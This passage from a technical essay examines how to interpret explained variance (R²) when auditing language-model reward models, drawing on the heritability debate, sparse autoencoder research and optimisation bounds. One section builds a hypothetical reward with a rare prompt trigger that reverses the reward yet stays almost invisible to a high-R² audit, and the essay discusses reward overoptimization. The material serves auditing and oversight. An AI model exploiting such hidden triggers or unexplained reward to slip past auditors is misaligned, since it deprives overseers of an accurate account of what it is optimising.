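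Here $\bar r_x$ is the mean reward of the responses to prompt $x$. R² on pooled data counts both parts, but best-of-n uses only the second, since it compares responses to the same prompt. GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), the training algorithm that Chen and colleagues mostly used with open-source reward models, also uses only the second part. For each prompt, the policy generates a group of responses, eight in their experiments. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each response's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If an easy prompt raises all eight rewards by three points, the subtraction removes that increase.

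Training on comparisons also does not determine the between-prompt part of the reward. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski point out in *Poolwise* that a developer could set the between-prompt share of the variance anywhere from zero to just below one by adding a different constant to the scores for each prompt, without changing any ranking within a prompt. Two reward models that agree on every pair of responses to the same prompt can therefore give very different values of R² for the same objectives.

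Consider a reward whose between-prompt variance is four times its within-prompt variance:

| Part of the reward | Variance | Share explained | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between prompts | 4 | 95% | 3.8 |
| Within prompts | 1 | 30% | 0.3 |
| Total | 5 | 82% | 4.1 |

The explanation accounts for 82% of reward variance overall but 30% within prompts. The within-prompt figure is the relevant one for best-of-n and GRPO, because both compare responses to the same prompt. If rewards are roughly normal, a within-prompt R² of 30% means the explanation identifies the higher-reward response in about 68% of pairs. Someone who took the 82% to apply within prompts would expect about 86%. An explanation that predicted only each prompt's average reward would still account for 76% of the overall variance, even though it could not distinguish between responses to the same prompt.

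An objective can predict the average reward for each prompt without affecting which response to that prompt scores highest. For example, nearly every response to a programming request will score high on "includes working code", and responses to other requests will score low. If the reward model gives programming answers higher scores, this objective gets a large weight, even if all the answers to any given request contain working code.

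The weights can differ too. *Poolwise* uses one set of rated responses to compare how steeply reward rises with human helpfulness ratings across prompts and within them. Across prompts, a one-standard-deviation increase in helpfulness went with an increase in reward of 0.53 to 0.75 standard deviations, depending on the reward model. Within prompts, the increase in reward was 0.34 to 0.54 standard deviations, and it was smaller than the across-prompt increase for all six models. A regression on pooled responses mixes the two slopes, so its weight would overstate how much helpfulness matters when comparing responses to the same prompt.

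An auditor can isolate the within-prompt part by subtracting each prompt's mean from the rewards and from the objective scores before fitting. For GRPO, it also makes sense to divide the rewards by each prompt's standard deviation, which puts all prompts on the same scale, as GRPO does. Otherwise the prompts with the widest reward spread dominate the fit.

Such an audit needs several responses per prompt from the same policy. An Obj-Disco trajectory has one response from each checkpoint, so responses to the same prompt differ partly because they come from different stages of training. If answers get longer and rewards rise during training, length will correlate with reward along the trajectory, but it may still be useless for predicting which of eight answers from one checkpoint scores highest.

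### The split in real reward models

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski designed *Poolwise* to test how well reward models select training data from a pool that spans many prompts. They ran 18 published scorers (15 reward models and three open LLM judges) on two collections of human-rated responses. From HelpSteer they used 378 prompts with four responses each, and one annotator had rated each response for helpfulness from 0 to 4. From HelpSteer2 they used 519 prompts with two responses each, rated by several people. The main analysis covers six reward models with seven to eight billion parameters. The table gives the share of variance that lies between prompts.

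| Source of the scores | HelpSteer2 | HelpSteer |
|---|---|---|
| Six main reward models | 34% to 64% | 45% to 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 as judge | 46% | 60% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 as judge | 50% | 55% |
| Human ratings | −1% | 26% |

(The estimate can fall slightly below zero when the true share is close to zero.) About half of the variance in these rewards is therefore irrelevant to best-of-n and GRPO. On HelpSteer2, the reward models' average scores differ widely from prompt to prompt, while the human ratings hardly do. Some of these differences follow superficial properties of the prompt. Every reward model tested gave lower average rewards to responses to the longer half of single-turn HelpSteer2 prompts, by up to 0.39 standard deviations, while the human ratings showed no clear difference. An objective that varied with prompt length would explain some of this variance.

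The measured shares show the opposite pattern from the worked case. On HelpSteer2, the five human ratings (helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity) explain 31% to 42% of the within-prompt variance but only 6% to 33% of the between-prompt variance. For one Skywork model, 53% of the variance lies between prompts. The ratings explain 12% of that part and 39% of the rest, or about 25% of the total. This pooled figure would understate the ratings' relevance to best-of-n, and nobody can tell from a pooled R² alone whether it overstates or understates that relevance.

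Variance between prompts matters when filtering a dataset. The team kept the top 30% of HelpSteer responses by raw score, and these had an average helpfulness rating of 3.20 to 3.33 on a 0-to-4 scale, against 2.83 for random selection. The team then repeated the selection after subtracting from each score the mean reward of twelve other responses to the same prompt. This didn't change the ranking of responses within any prompt, but it lowered the average helpfulness of the selected responses for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points.

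A training experiment supports the same conclusion. The team trained small reward models on HelpSteer ratings, including the prompt's mean rating in the target for only some of them. At 1.7 billion parameters, the models trained without the prompt mean ordered slightly more within-prompt pairs correctly (76.1% against 75.3%), but the responses they selected were rated 0.118 points lower. A preliminary test found no difference between policies trained on the two kinds of selection, so it remains unproven that better-rated data improves the final policy. Still, an auditor of a data filter has reason to report R² on the pooled scores, while only the within-prompt figure is suitable for best-of-n or GRPO.

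### Noisy judges, extra objectives and overlap

The way auditors measure objectives also affects R². Suppose an LLM judge's score equals the true quality plus random error. The reliability $\lambda$ is the share of the score's variance that comes from the true quality. With one objective, least squares shrinks the weight from $b$ to $\lambda b$, and R² falls to $\lambda$ times its value with perfect scores. At a reliability of 0.5, an objective that accounts for 80% of the reward variance appears to account for 40%, and a weight of 3 appears as 1.5. Some of the apparently unexplained variance may therefore come from error in the judge's scores.

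Judges can also lose information by bunching their scores. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski asked three open judges to rate responses from 1 to 5, the most probable rating was 5 for 55% to 77% of the responses, depending on the judge. This bunching shrinks $v$ in Shalizi's formula. Even after rating each response ten times, the two Claude judges gave both responses to the same prompt equal average scores in 36% and 27% of pairs, and a tie doesn't help predict which response earns more reward.

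A separate problem is that judges disagree with people. Chen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.497 between human and model scores, so either set linearly predicts only about a quarter (0.497²) of the variance in the other. People are inconsistent too, which accounts for some of the gap. On HelpSteer2, the reliability of a single rater's helpfulness score is about 0.62. If Chen's participants were equally consistent, the judge's correlation with a human score free of rater noise would be 0.497/√0.62, or about 0.63.

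The judge's disagreement with human opinion need not lower R², because the regression uses the judge's scores. Suppose a single objective, as scored by the judge, explains 90% of the reward, and the reward follows the judge even where the judge departs from human opinion. With ideal human scores, R² would then be about 0.9 × 0.63², or 36%. Habits shared by the judge and the model supplying the reward can raise R² in this way. In some of the experiments with known objectives, GPT-4.1-mini supplied the reward and GPT-4o-mini scored the objectives, and two models from the same company may well make similar mistakes.

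Adding objectives also pushes R² up. On the responses used for fitting, R² never falls, because least squares can give a new objective a weight of zero. With $N$ responses, $k$ objectives of pure noise produce an average R² of $k/(N-1)$, which is 20% for 20 objectives and 100 responses. *Poolwise* contains a real example, a regression that predicts each HelpSteer2 prompt's mean reward from an embedding of the prompt. It explained 38% to 53% of the variance on the prompts used for fitting, but 7% to 31% on prompts left out of the fit.

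Obj-Disco's held-out last checkpoint only partly guards against this. In each round, the search uses the error on that checkpoint to choose among up to 18 candidate objectives, so the chosen objective's result is partly luck. An unbiased estimate requires responses that the search did not use. Chen and colleagues recommend that the search stop adding objectives when the error barely improves or when a new objective repeats an old one.

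When objectives are correlated, the variance they explain can't be divided between them in a unique way. In the antibiotics example, detail and warmth were uncorrelated, so their shares of 54% and 36% could be added together. But if detail and length each had a correlation of 0.8 with the reward and of 0.8 with each other, together they would explain 71%. If detail entered the regression first, it would be credited with 64% and length would add 7%. If length entered first, the shares would swap. As King notes, the order of entry changes each variable's marginal contribution to R² but not the coefficients of the full regression.

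Those coefficients are also affected by overlap, because the data provide little basis for dividing weight between two qualities that usually occur together. In four runs of Obj-Disco on the helpfulness reward model, the main objective was about detail or informativeness, worded slightly differently each time, and its weights were 0.35, 0.71, 0.33 and 0.78. In the run with 0.35, length and verbosity had another 0.27. Overlap probably explains part of this variation, though the random choice of prompts and candidates must contribute too.

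### What a fixed sample allows

The political scientist Robert Luskin defended R² against King's criticisms, and King (1991), in *'Truth' Is Stranger Than Prediction, More Questionable Than Causal Inference*, accepted that Luskin had rightly qualified several of them and had shown how to get useful information from R². The case for R² is strongest when the sample is fixed and the auditor describes it. In a fixed sample, the variance of the reward is constant, so the explanation with the higher R² always has the lower mean squared error.

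Two explanations of the same reward model can then be compared directly. If both auditors use the same prompts, responses and formula, and neither has used those responses for fitting or searching, then an explanation that scores 85% accounts for more of the variance than one that scores 82%, subject to sampling error. That error can be large even with 519 prompts. For the Skywork model above, the ratings explain 12% of between-prompt variance, with a 95% interval from 1% to 22%. Resampling the prompts and recomputing both scores each time shows whether a three-point gap is likely to persist with other prompts.

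With a fixed sample, an auditor can also test one list of objectives on several reward models, or on successive versions of one, provided they subtract the prompt means first. Otherwise the arbitrary per-prompt constants could determine how the models rank. Even with the means removed, the highest R² may come with the largest errors in reward points, as with Political QA.

A 90% share of explained variance from an audit of coding prompts is not comparable with a 60% share from an audit of medical prompts, just as a heritability estimate from one population does not carry over to another. If both audits examine the same reward model, the weights and the root-mean-square residual are better for comparing them, because in Shalizi's formula they do not change when the spread of the features changes. But they stay the same only while the relation between the features and the reward does, and that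 relation may be different for the responses that training moves the policy towards, which the auditor may never have sampled.

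## What the heritability debate teaches about "explained"

Geneticists have argued for half a century about a figure with the same form as R². Heritability is the share of the variation in a trait, such as height, that goes with genetic differences between individuals. It has a broad and a narrow version:

$$H^2=\frac{V_G}{V_P}\qquad\qquad h^2=\frac{V_A}{V_P}$$

Here $V_P$ is the variance of the trait in a population. $V_G$ is the variance of the genetic values, where a genotype's genetic value is the average trait value of everyone with that genotype. $V_A$ is the additive part of $V_G$, which a weighted sum over gene variants can capture. Narrow heritability, $V_A/V_P$, is closer than broad heritability, $V_G/V_P$, to R² in a reward audit, with gene variants in place of objectives and the trait in place of the reward. Subtracting the prompt means also has a precedent. Visscher, Hill and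 Wray (2008) note in *Heritability in the genomics era* that the denominator usually leaves out variation due to known factors such as sex and age.

The debate became heated because of what people inferred from high heritability. In 1969 the psychologist Arthur Jensen argued that because the heritability of IQ scores was about 80%, the gap in average scores between black and white Americans had to reflect genetic differences. His critics showed that this doesn't follow, and the debate exposed several ways to misread a share of variance, each of which has a counterpart in reward audits.

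### Shares of variance and shares of causation

The best-known criticism is Lewontin's *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, published in 1974 and reprinted in 2006. If two men build a wall by laying bricks, we can measure their contributions by counting each man's bricks. But if one man mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, comparing the volumes of mortar and brick would be absurd. Genes and environment combine in the second way, so nobody can say how many inches of a man's height come from his genes. Geneticists therefore ask how much of the difference between people is associated with genetic differences. Lewontin objects that they then treat the answer as if it showed how much of a man's height comes from his genes.

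He wanted to study the norm of reaction instead, a table or curve showing the trait that each genotype develops in each environment. In one of his examples, which shows the survival of fruit-fly larvae at three temperatures, many of the curves cross, so a genotype that does better than another at one temperature does worse at a different one. The result of an analysis of variance depends both on these curves and on how common each genotype and temperature is in the population, and it doesn't separate the two.

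The equivalent for a reward is a table that lists the score for each combination of qualities. Suppose a reward model gives 4 points to a response that is both correct and clear and 0 to any other response, so it treats the two qualities alike. Suppose also that correctness and clarity vary independently.

| Audit sample | Share from correctness | Share from clarity | Share from their interaction |
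|---|---|---|---|
| 90% correct, 50% clear | 9% | 82% | 9% |
| 50% correct, 90% clear | 82% | 9% | 9% |
| 50% correct, 50% clear | 33% | 33% | 33% |

An auditor would report that the reward is mostly about clarity if given the first sample, and mostly about correctness if given the second. In both cases, the auditor would be describing which quality varied more among the responses in the sample.

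Removing a source of variation does not necessarily reduce the total variance by that source's share. In the last sample, the reward has a variance of 3. If the developer makes every response clear, half the responses earn 4 points and half earn nothing, so the variance rises to 4. Lewontin made the same point against Jensen, who had described genetic variance as the variation that would remain if everyone had the same environment.

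The practical danger is that people will use the figure to predict what an intervention can do. A trait can have a heritability of 1.0 and still change completely when the environment does. Phenylketonuria is an inherited inability to process phenylalanine, a component of most protein. It used to cause severe intellectual disability, but a diet low in phenylalanine now prevents this. Similarly, a list of objectives could explain all of the reward while every prompt carries the same instructions, then fail when the developer changes those instructions.

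### Causes that do not vary

In *How heritability misleads about race*, Block (1995) distinguishes heritability from genetic determination. Genes determine that people have five fingers on each hand, yet the heritability of finger number is almost certainly very low, because hardly anyone has genes for a different number and most of the variation comes from accidents and problems in fetal development. A trait can also be highly heritable without being genetically determined. When only women wore earrings, wearing them was highly heritable because the difference between wearers and non-wearers coincided with a chromosomal difference.

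The counterpart of the finger case is a quality that affects the reward model's scores but never differs among the audited responses. Movva and colleagues distinguish a dataset's measurable preferences, the features on which the two responses in a pair differ, from its expressed preferences, the features that predict which response people chose. If both responses in every pair reflect secular values, or both reflect traditional ones, the dataset cannot show which values the annotators prefer, however strongly they feel.

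How a developer generates the responses has a large effect on what can be measured. The annotators of PRISM and of Community Alignment, another preference dataset, received the same instruction to start conversations about values. PRISM sampled its responses from 21 language models with a good deal of randomness, and they differed mainly in style, tone and whether the model engaged with the topic. Community Alignment had a single model write four responses with "diverse values", and these differed in content, for example in whether they recommended luxury or budget options. One of the strongest preferences in that dataset is against emphasising sustainability, which lowered a response's chance of winning by 34 percentage points. Annotators could express this preference only because the responses differed in whether they emphasised sustainability.

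Such gaps don't lower R². If a reward model would give 1,000 points for revealing a user's password, but no response in the audit reveals one, that bonus adds nothing to the variance, and an explanation that omits it can still reach 100%. The remedy is to write and score some responses that do reveal a password.

Word count in the antibiotics example could be like the earrings, because it would predict the reward as well as detail does even if the reward model ignored length.

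### Within one policy and between two

Jensen reasoned from differences within groups to a difference between groups. Lewontin answered with a thought experiment about corn, which Schraiber and Edge (2024) generalise in *Heritability within groups is uninformative about differences among groups*. A farmer sows two fields with the same genetic mix of seed. Conditions are uniform within each field but better in one than in the other. All the variation within a field is genetic, and the whole difference between the two averages is environmental. Similarly, IQ is highly heritable within a generation, yet Block cites a 21-point rise in the Dutch average between 1952 and 1982, which is far too fast for genetic change.

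For two groups, let $\delta_G$ be the difference between their average genetic values and $\delta_E$ the difference due to environment. Schraiber and Edge write the between-group heritability as

$$h_B^2=\frac{\delta_G^2}{(\delta_G+\delta_E)^2}$$

This formula has no term for variation within the groups, so we can infer nothing about the result from heritability within them, even if we know it perfectly. The result can also exceed 1 when genes and environment push in opposite directions. Because $\delta_G$ is squared, we cannot tell from the formula which group has the genetic advantage.

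In a reward audit, the two groups are the audited policy's responses and a later policy's responses. The explained reward corresponds to the genetic value, and the residual to the environment. Suppose the later policy earns one point more on average and $h_B^2$ is 9, a value Schraiber and Edge use in a simulation. Two very different histories are consistent with these numbers.

| Change in explained reward | Change in average residual | Change in actual reward |
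|---|---|---|
| +3 | −2 | +1 |
| −3 | +4 | +1 |

In the second row, the policy has become worse on the named objectives, but something unnamed has raised its reward by more than that loss. An R² of 95% on the audited policy's responses is compatible with either row. The auditor could refit the explanation to the later policy's responses and get 95% again, because a new starting value would absorb the four points. The auditor can distinguish the rows by applying the old explanation unchanged to the new responses, which gives the change in explained reward directly.

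The behavioural geneticist John DeFries objected that the corn example is a special case, and he derived a formula linking the two kinds of heritability:

$$h_B^2\approx h_W^2\,\frac{(1-t)\,r}{(1-r)\,t}$$

Here $h_W^2$ is the heritability within groups, $t$ is the share of the trait's variance that lies between groups, and $r$ is the same share for the genetic values. The formula is correct, but it needs $r$, which nobody can estimate without controlling the environment. Without that control, the result depends on the value assumed for $r$. With $h_W^2=0.9$ and $t=0.2$, the result is 0 if $r$ is 0, 0.9 if $r$ is 0.2, and 3.6 if $r$ is 0.5.

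### Additive variance without additive causes

Most audits predict the reward from a weighted sum of objectives. Genetics shows why a good fit does not establish that the reward model itself adds up separate bonuses.

Hill, Goddard and Visscher (2008), in *Data and Theory Point to Mainly Additive Genetic Variance for Complex Traits*, find that additive variance usually makes up more than half of the genetic variance and often close to all of it. Some of their evidence comes from Australian twins, whose correlations across 86 traits averaged 0.58 for identical pairs and 0.29 for fraternal pairs. Fraternal twins share about half of their genetic variation, so purely additive effects would produce a ratio of two. Interactions between genes would raise the ratio and a shared family environment would lower it, but they consider it unlikely that the two cancel exactly. In yeast, *Genetic interactions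 contribute less than additive effects to quantitative trait variation* attributes 43% of the variation to additive effects and 9% to interactions between pairs of genes.

Hill and colleagues do not conclude from this that genes act additively. In their two-gene model, variant B raises the trait in individuals with two copies of variant C and lowers it by the same amount in individuals with none. The additive share of the genetic variance is zero when both variants have a frequency of 50%, but 88% when both have a frequency of 10%. If B stays at 50% and C falls to 1%, their formula gives 98%. Almost everyone then lacks C, so B has nearly the same effect across the population.

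A reward with a rare trigger has the same structure. Suppose a reward model gives a response 1 point for a certain behaviour, but −1 if the prompt contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase. Responses without the behaviour get 0. Half of the responses show the behaviour, and the prompt contains the trigger for 1% of those with the behaviour and 1% of those without it.

The average reward is 0.495 − 0.005 = 0.49. The average squared reward is 0.5, since half the responses earn either 1 or −1. The variance is therefore 0.5 − 0.49² = 0.2599. Responses with the behaviour earn 0.98 on average and the others earn 0, so an explanation with the behaviour as its only objective gives it a weight of 0.98. The explained reward has a variance of 0.98² × 0.25 = 0.2401, which gives

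$$R^2=\frac{0.2401}{0.2599}=0.924$$

This explanation accounts for 92% of the reward variance, but it describes the reward as always encouraging the behaviour. On the triggered prompts, the reward discourages the behaviour just as strongly, and R² on those prompts alone is −6.8.

Adding the trigger as a second objective raises R² to 96%, but the weighted sum still gets the direction wrong. For triggered prompts, it predicts a reward of −0.99 without the behaviour and −0.01 with it, when the actual rewards are 0 and −1. Capturing this reversal requires an interaction term between behaviour and trigger, which accounts for the last 4% of the variance. Rare interactions would therefore be easy to miss in the ablation by Chen and colleagues, where allowing for interactions hardly changed Model-Fit.

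The figure depends on how often the trigger appears, although the reward model is the same throughout:

| Responses with the trigger | Weight of the behaviour | R² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | +0.998 | 99% |
| 1% | +0.98 | 92% |
| 10% | +0.80 | 47% |
| 50% | 0 | 0% |
| 99% | −0.98 | 92% |

Additive variance is large partly because the usual method fits the additive term first and attributes as much variance to it as possible. *The Genetic Architecture of Quantitative Traits Cannot Be Inferred from Variance Component Analysis* (Huang and Mackay, 2016) gives that priority to other terms, using height data from 5,497 unrelated people of European ancestry. One version assumes that the rarer variant of every genetic marker is recessive. Another pairs the markers at random and assumes that only the combinations matter. Both assumptions are arbitrary, yet each version accounted for a substantial share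 of the variance in height, and more than the additive version did. A large additive variance is therefore not a good reason to dismiss interactions, because the same reasoning would use these results to dismiss additive effects.

Rewriting an objective can have the same effect in an audit. In the trigger example, "shows the behaviour, unless the trigger is present" explains 98% of the variance on its own, while "shows the behaviour" explains 92%. Both count as excellent fits, but they differ on every triggered prompt.

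A shortfall in explained variance is more informative than a good fit. *Pervasive context-dependent effects in the genetic architecture of complex and quantitative traits* reports that genes accounted for 95% to 99% of the variation in ten yeast traits, but that purely additive effects accounted for only 38% to 76%. Environment and measurement error can explain little of that gap, so it must come largely from interactions. The same inference is possible in principle for a reward model, because it normally gives the same text the same score every time. Any variance an explanation misses must come from the text in some way, through a quality the explanation omits, an interaction, or an error in the judge's scores.

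### What heritability is good for

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Heritability*, most philosophers of biology regard broad heritability as uninformative about causes, but some disagree. Egeland's *Heritability and Etiology* (2023) argues that heritability can be evidence of causation without proving it. Causes are associated with their effects, changing a cause changes the effect, and the effect would have been different if the cause had been different. Egeland holds that a heritability above zero indicates all three, and so makes it more likely that genetic differences cause some of the differences in the trait. Scientists learned that smoking causes cancer in a similar way, from associations that remained after they controlled for other factors, before anyone knew the whole mechanism.

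The argument assumes that genes and environments do not interact strongly and do not vary together. A thought experiment by Christopher Jencks and others shows what happens when they do. If a society denies schooling to red-haired children, genes for red hair will predict low test scores. Another weakness is that Egeland derives the claim about changing a cause from the equation that defines the trait's variance as a sum of genetic and environmental parts, so the claim is an assumption of the model rather than an observation.

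For rewards, reverse causation is not a concern, because a score cannot influence the response it grades. Common causes are still a serious problem, because the same language model writes every part of a response. A high R² therefore gives an auditor good reason to test the named objectives first, but it is a poor substitute for testing them.

Using heritability to predict the effect of selection is less controversial. Breeders use the equation $R=h^2S$, where $S$ is how far the selected parents exceed the population average and $R$ is how far their offspring exceed it. With a heritability of 0.3, which is typical for milk yield, cows bred from parents that yield 1,000 litres above average will yield about 300 litres above average. Breeders can predict this without knowing how any gene works. Lewontin accepted this use, and it is why Huang and Mackay call additive variance and narrow heritability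 the foundation of their field.

The same algebra applies to choosing responses by their reward. Suppose the explained and actual rewards are roughly normal, and best-of-n raises the actual reward by 2 points. If the within-prompt R² is 0.9, about 1.8 of those points come from the explained reward and 0.2 from the residual. Like the breeder's forecast, this estimate holds for the population in which R² was measured, and for selection mild enough to stay within it.

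### What auditors can do that geneticists cannot

Lewontin admitted that nobody can measure norms of reaction for complex human traits, because that would mean raising the same genotype in many environments. Auditors of reward models don't have this limitation. They can score the same response under a thousand different prompts, or a thousand versions of a response that differ in one sentence. Developers can also change the training data and train the model again.

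Movva and colleagues did this with the LMArena votes, in which people tended to vote against refusals. They used the refusal feature to find examples where voters had favoured harmful content, and relabelled them. A reward model trained on the corrected data scored 37% higher on the safety part of RewardBench 2, a standard test for reward models, with no loss in overall performance. Changing those labels changed what the model learned, whatever the reasons for the original votes, and a regression on those votes could only have suggested this effect.

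Researchers can also intervene inside the network, and the results can contradict a breakdown that adds up perfectly. In *reward-lens*, Nadaf (2026) studied two public reward models, ArmoRM and one from the Skywork family. Each has 32 layers, with an attention block and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) in every layer, making 64 main components. The last step multiplies a list of internal numbers by fixed weights and adds up the products. Because the internal numbers are a sum of the components' outputs, the reward splits into one contribution from each component, plus the input's contribution and a constant. The split is exact for Skywork, so it accounts for 100% of the reward by construction, but it is an approximation for ArmoRM, which combines 19 separate scores.

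To find out which components matter causally, Nadaf used activation patching. While the model reads the preferred response in a pair, the experimenter replaces one component's output with its output for the rejected response. The change in reward measures how much the preference depended on that component. Ranking components by this causal effect did not agree with ranking them by contribution. The average rank correlation between the two was −0.256 in Skywork and −0.027 in ArmoRM, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none.

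For one helpfulness pair, the three largest contributions in Skywork came from the last three MLPs, at 5.60, 1.90 and 0.91 points. Replacing the output of these MLPs barely changed the reward, but replacing the output of the first MLP changed it by 30.31 points. Nadaf attributes the difference to redundancy, since parallel paths can compensate for a late component but nothing downstream can compensate for an early one.

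The experiment used only one pair of responses for each of three qualities in each model. Swapping the output of the first layer is also nearly the same as swapping the text itself, so a large effect there is unsurprising and is little evidence of which qualities the reward favours. The breakdown covers parts of a network rather than objectives stated in plain words. The experiment does show that an account of a reward can explain all of it and still rank the causes wrongly.

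Nadaf had more success with another test in the same work, which added directions representing concepts such as agreement, verbosity and hedging to Skywork's internal state. The reward rose linearly with the amount added, at a rate nearly proportional to how closely each direction aligned with the final weights. This proportionality follows from the arithmetic if the directions are added just before the final step, where the reward is a plain sum. Lewontin also allowed for this exception, noting that an analysis of variance does recover the underlying relations when effects are additive under all conditions.

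### Replacing activations with their reconstructions

Research on sparse autoencoders directly tests whether unexplained variance matters. A sparse autoencoder rebuilds a language model's activations, the numbers that one layer passes to the next, from a small set of features. Researchers report the share of the activations' variance that it explains. They can then replace the original activations with the rebuilt ones and see whether the model still works.

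High explained variance and usefulness often go together. *TRAIL-UKB* (2026) describes autoencoders for a small medical model that predicts diagnoses. They explained more than 99.7% of the variance in each of two layers, and when their reconstructions replaced the original activations, the model's top prediction stayed the same in 98.6% and 98.1% of cases. In *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025), autoencoders trained for a single domain explained about 15% to 20% more variance than general-purpose ones and preserved more of the language model's performance.

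A reconstruction of a network's activations can also explain most of their variance while losing information the network uses. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) treats explained variance as a secondary measure because it does not account for how reconstruction errors affect later parts of the network. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, show that in the language model Qwen-2.5-7B, about 99.9% of the variance in the middle-layer activations lies along a single direction. This variance comes from a few enormous values that are often much the same whatever the text. A reconstruction that got only this direction right would still explain about 99.9% of the variance.

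Let $w$ be the share of the variance along the dominant direction. If the autoencoder reconstructs that direction almost perfectly, then

$$\text{unexplained share of the total}\approx(1-w)\times\text{unexplained share of the rest}$$

The autoencoders for Qwen explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained, about 890 times the unexplained share of the total. Delisle and Tan then trained new autoencoders with the dominant direction removed, and added it back afterwards. For Qwen, this reduced the error in the remaining directions by 33.9%, which would raise the total explained variance only from 99.96% to about 99.98%. Yet among the models with a strongly dominant direction, inserting the reconstruction did up to 44% less harm after the change.

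Reconstructions can also fail on unfamiliar inputs. In *Line of Sight* (2025), a model that answers questions about images lost only a little accuracy when reconstructions replaced its image activations. When the text activations were also replaced, accuracy dropped to near chance and the answers became incoherent. The researchers suspect this happened because they had trained the autoencoders mainly on image captions and simple instructions, while the test used more complex multiple-choice questions.

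The results of interventions need checking too. In GPT-2, an older language model, Delisle and Tan ranked an autoencoder's features by how much the model's predictions suffered when each was switched off. On average, 47 of the top 50 had no match when they retrained the autoencoder from a different random starting point. Several features had jointly rebuilt the dominant direction, each with side effects that the others cancelled, so switching one off left the others' side effects uncancelled. In four models, removing only a feature's side effects reproduced 88% to 100% of the damage. The features looked important because of how the autoencoder had split the direction among them, and a second autoencoder split it differently. An auditor who finds a large effect by switching off a feature can guard against this mistake by fitting a second explanation independently and repeating the intervention.

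## What a high share does guarantee

A high R² supports two guarantees that hold however the errors are distributed. The first limits how many audited responses can have large errors. The second limits how far optimisation can move the average residual, and therefore how much of a reward gain can come from something the named objectives leave out. This second guarantee is strong under light optimisation but weakens as optimisation gets stronger, at a rate an auditor can calculate.

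### Large misses on the audited responses

Let σ be the standard deviation of the reward on the audit distribution. If R² is 0.9, the mean squared residual is 0.1σ². A response that the explanation misses by 2σ has a squared residual of 4σ². If more than 2.5% of responses had misses that large, they alone would push the mean above 0.025 × 4σ² = 0.1σ². At most 2.5% of the responses can therefore be that far off. This is Chebyshev's inequality, and for a miss of k standard deviations it reads

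$$\text{share of responses with } |r-\hat r|\ge k\sigma \;\le\; \frac{1-R^2}{k^2}$$

With the same R², at most 10% of responses can miss by 1σ, 1.1% by 3σ and 0.1% by 10σ.

The share of responses with large misses is usually far below this limit. If the residuals followed a normal curve, a miss of 2σ would occur about once in four billion responses. But an explanation that misses 2.5% of responses by 2σ and predicts the rest perfectly reaches the limit exactly, and it can have the same R² as an explanation with small errors everywhere.

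Best-of-n selection makes badly predicted responses more common. It can return one only if at least one of the n responses is badly predicted. If 2.5% of all responses are badly predicted, the chance of drawing at least one is 1 − 0.975ⁿ, which is 10% for n = 4, 33% for n = 16 and 92% for n = 100.

### How far optimisation can move the average residual

Optimisation changes how often the policy gives each response. Let $w$ be the ratio of the new probability to the old one:

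$$w(x,y)=\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

A response that the new policy gives three times as often has $w=3$. The average of any quantity under the new policy equals its average under the reference policy with each response weighted by $w$. For the residual $e=r-\hat r$, the change in the average is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[e]-\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[e]=\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}\left[(w-1)\,e\right]$$

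According to the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is at most the square root of the product of the two average squares. If the auditor measured R² on the reference policy's own responses, the average of $e^2$ is $(1-R^2)\sigma^2$, so

$$\left|\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[e]-\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[e]\right|\;\le\;\sigma\sqrt{(1-R^2)\,\chi^2},\qquad \chi^2=\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}\left[(w-1)^2\right]=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[w]-1$$

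Here χ² is the chi-squared divergence of the new policy from the reference policy, which is zero if the two are identical. If the new policy drops half of the reference policy's responses and gives the others twice as often, χ² is 1, and with an R² of 0.9 the average residual can move by at most 0.32σ. If it keeps only one response in a hundred, χ² is 99 and the limit is 3.1σ. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) uses the same average ratio, $\mathbb{E}_\pi[w]$, as a "coverage coefficient", which measures how well data from the reference policy represent another policy.

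The six responses about antibiotics provide a check on this limit. If the reference policy picks each with equal probability and optimisation always returns Response E, then E becomes six times as common and χ² is 5. Since R² was 0.904, the average residual can rise by at most 0.69σ, or 1.15 points. It actually rises from 0 to 1.0.

Training changes the responses but not the prompts, so only the within-prompt part of the residual can move the average. The within-prompt R² and standard deviation therefore give the more relevant limit.

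### Best-of-n

For best-of-n, χ² depends only on n if rewards vary continuously and no two responses share one. Rank the reference policy's responses to a prompt from 0 for the lowest reward to 1 for the highest. A random response is equally likely to have any rank $u$, while the best of n has density $nu^{n-1}$, which is also its ratio $w$. Averaging the squared ratio gives

$$\chi^2=\int_0^1 n^2u^{2n-2}\,du-1=\frac{n^2}{2n-1}-1=\frac{(n-1)^2}{2n-1}$$

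*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) derives this value and those for several other divergences. The formula is an upper bound when the reference policy has a finite set of possible responses or when some responses tie. The bound is close if there are no ties and n draws rarely repeat a response.

The table gives the resulting limits for an R² of 0.9, in standard deviations of the reward. The values in the last three columns also rely on assumptions about normal distributions.

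| n | χ² | General limit on the residual's gain | Limit if residuals are normal | Residual's gain if everything is jointly normal | Total gain in a normal reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.29 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 1.03 |
| 16 | 7.26 | 0.85 | 0.56 | 0.18 | 1.77 |
| 100 | 49.25 | 2.22 | 0.79 | 0.25 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 499.25 | 7.07 | 1.03 | 0.32 | 3.24 |

In the jointly normal case, exactly 10% of the gain comes from the residual at every n. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, analyze the same case for a proxy reward equal to the true reward plus independent noise. The true reward and the noise each contribute to the gain in proportion to their variance. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) also finds that the true reward is a fixed fraction of the proxy reward in this case.

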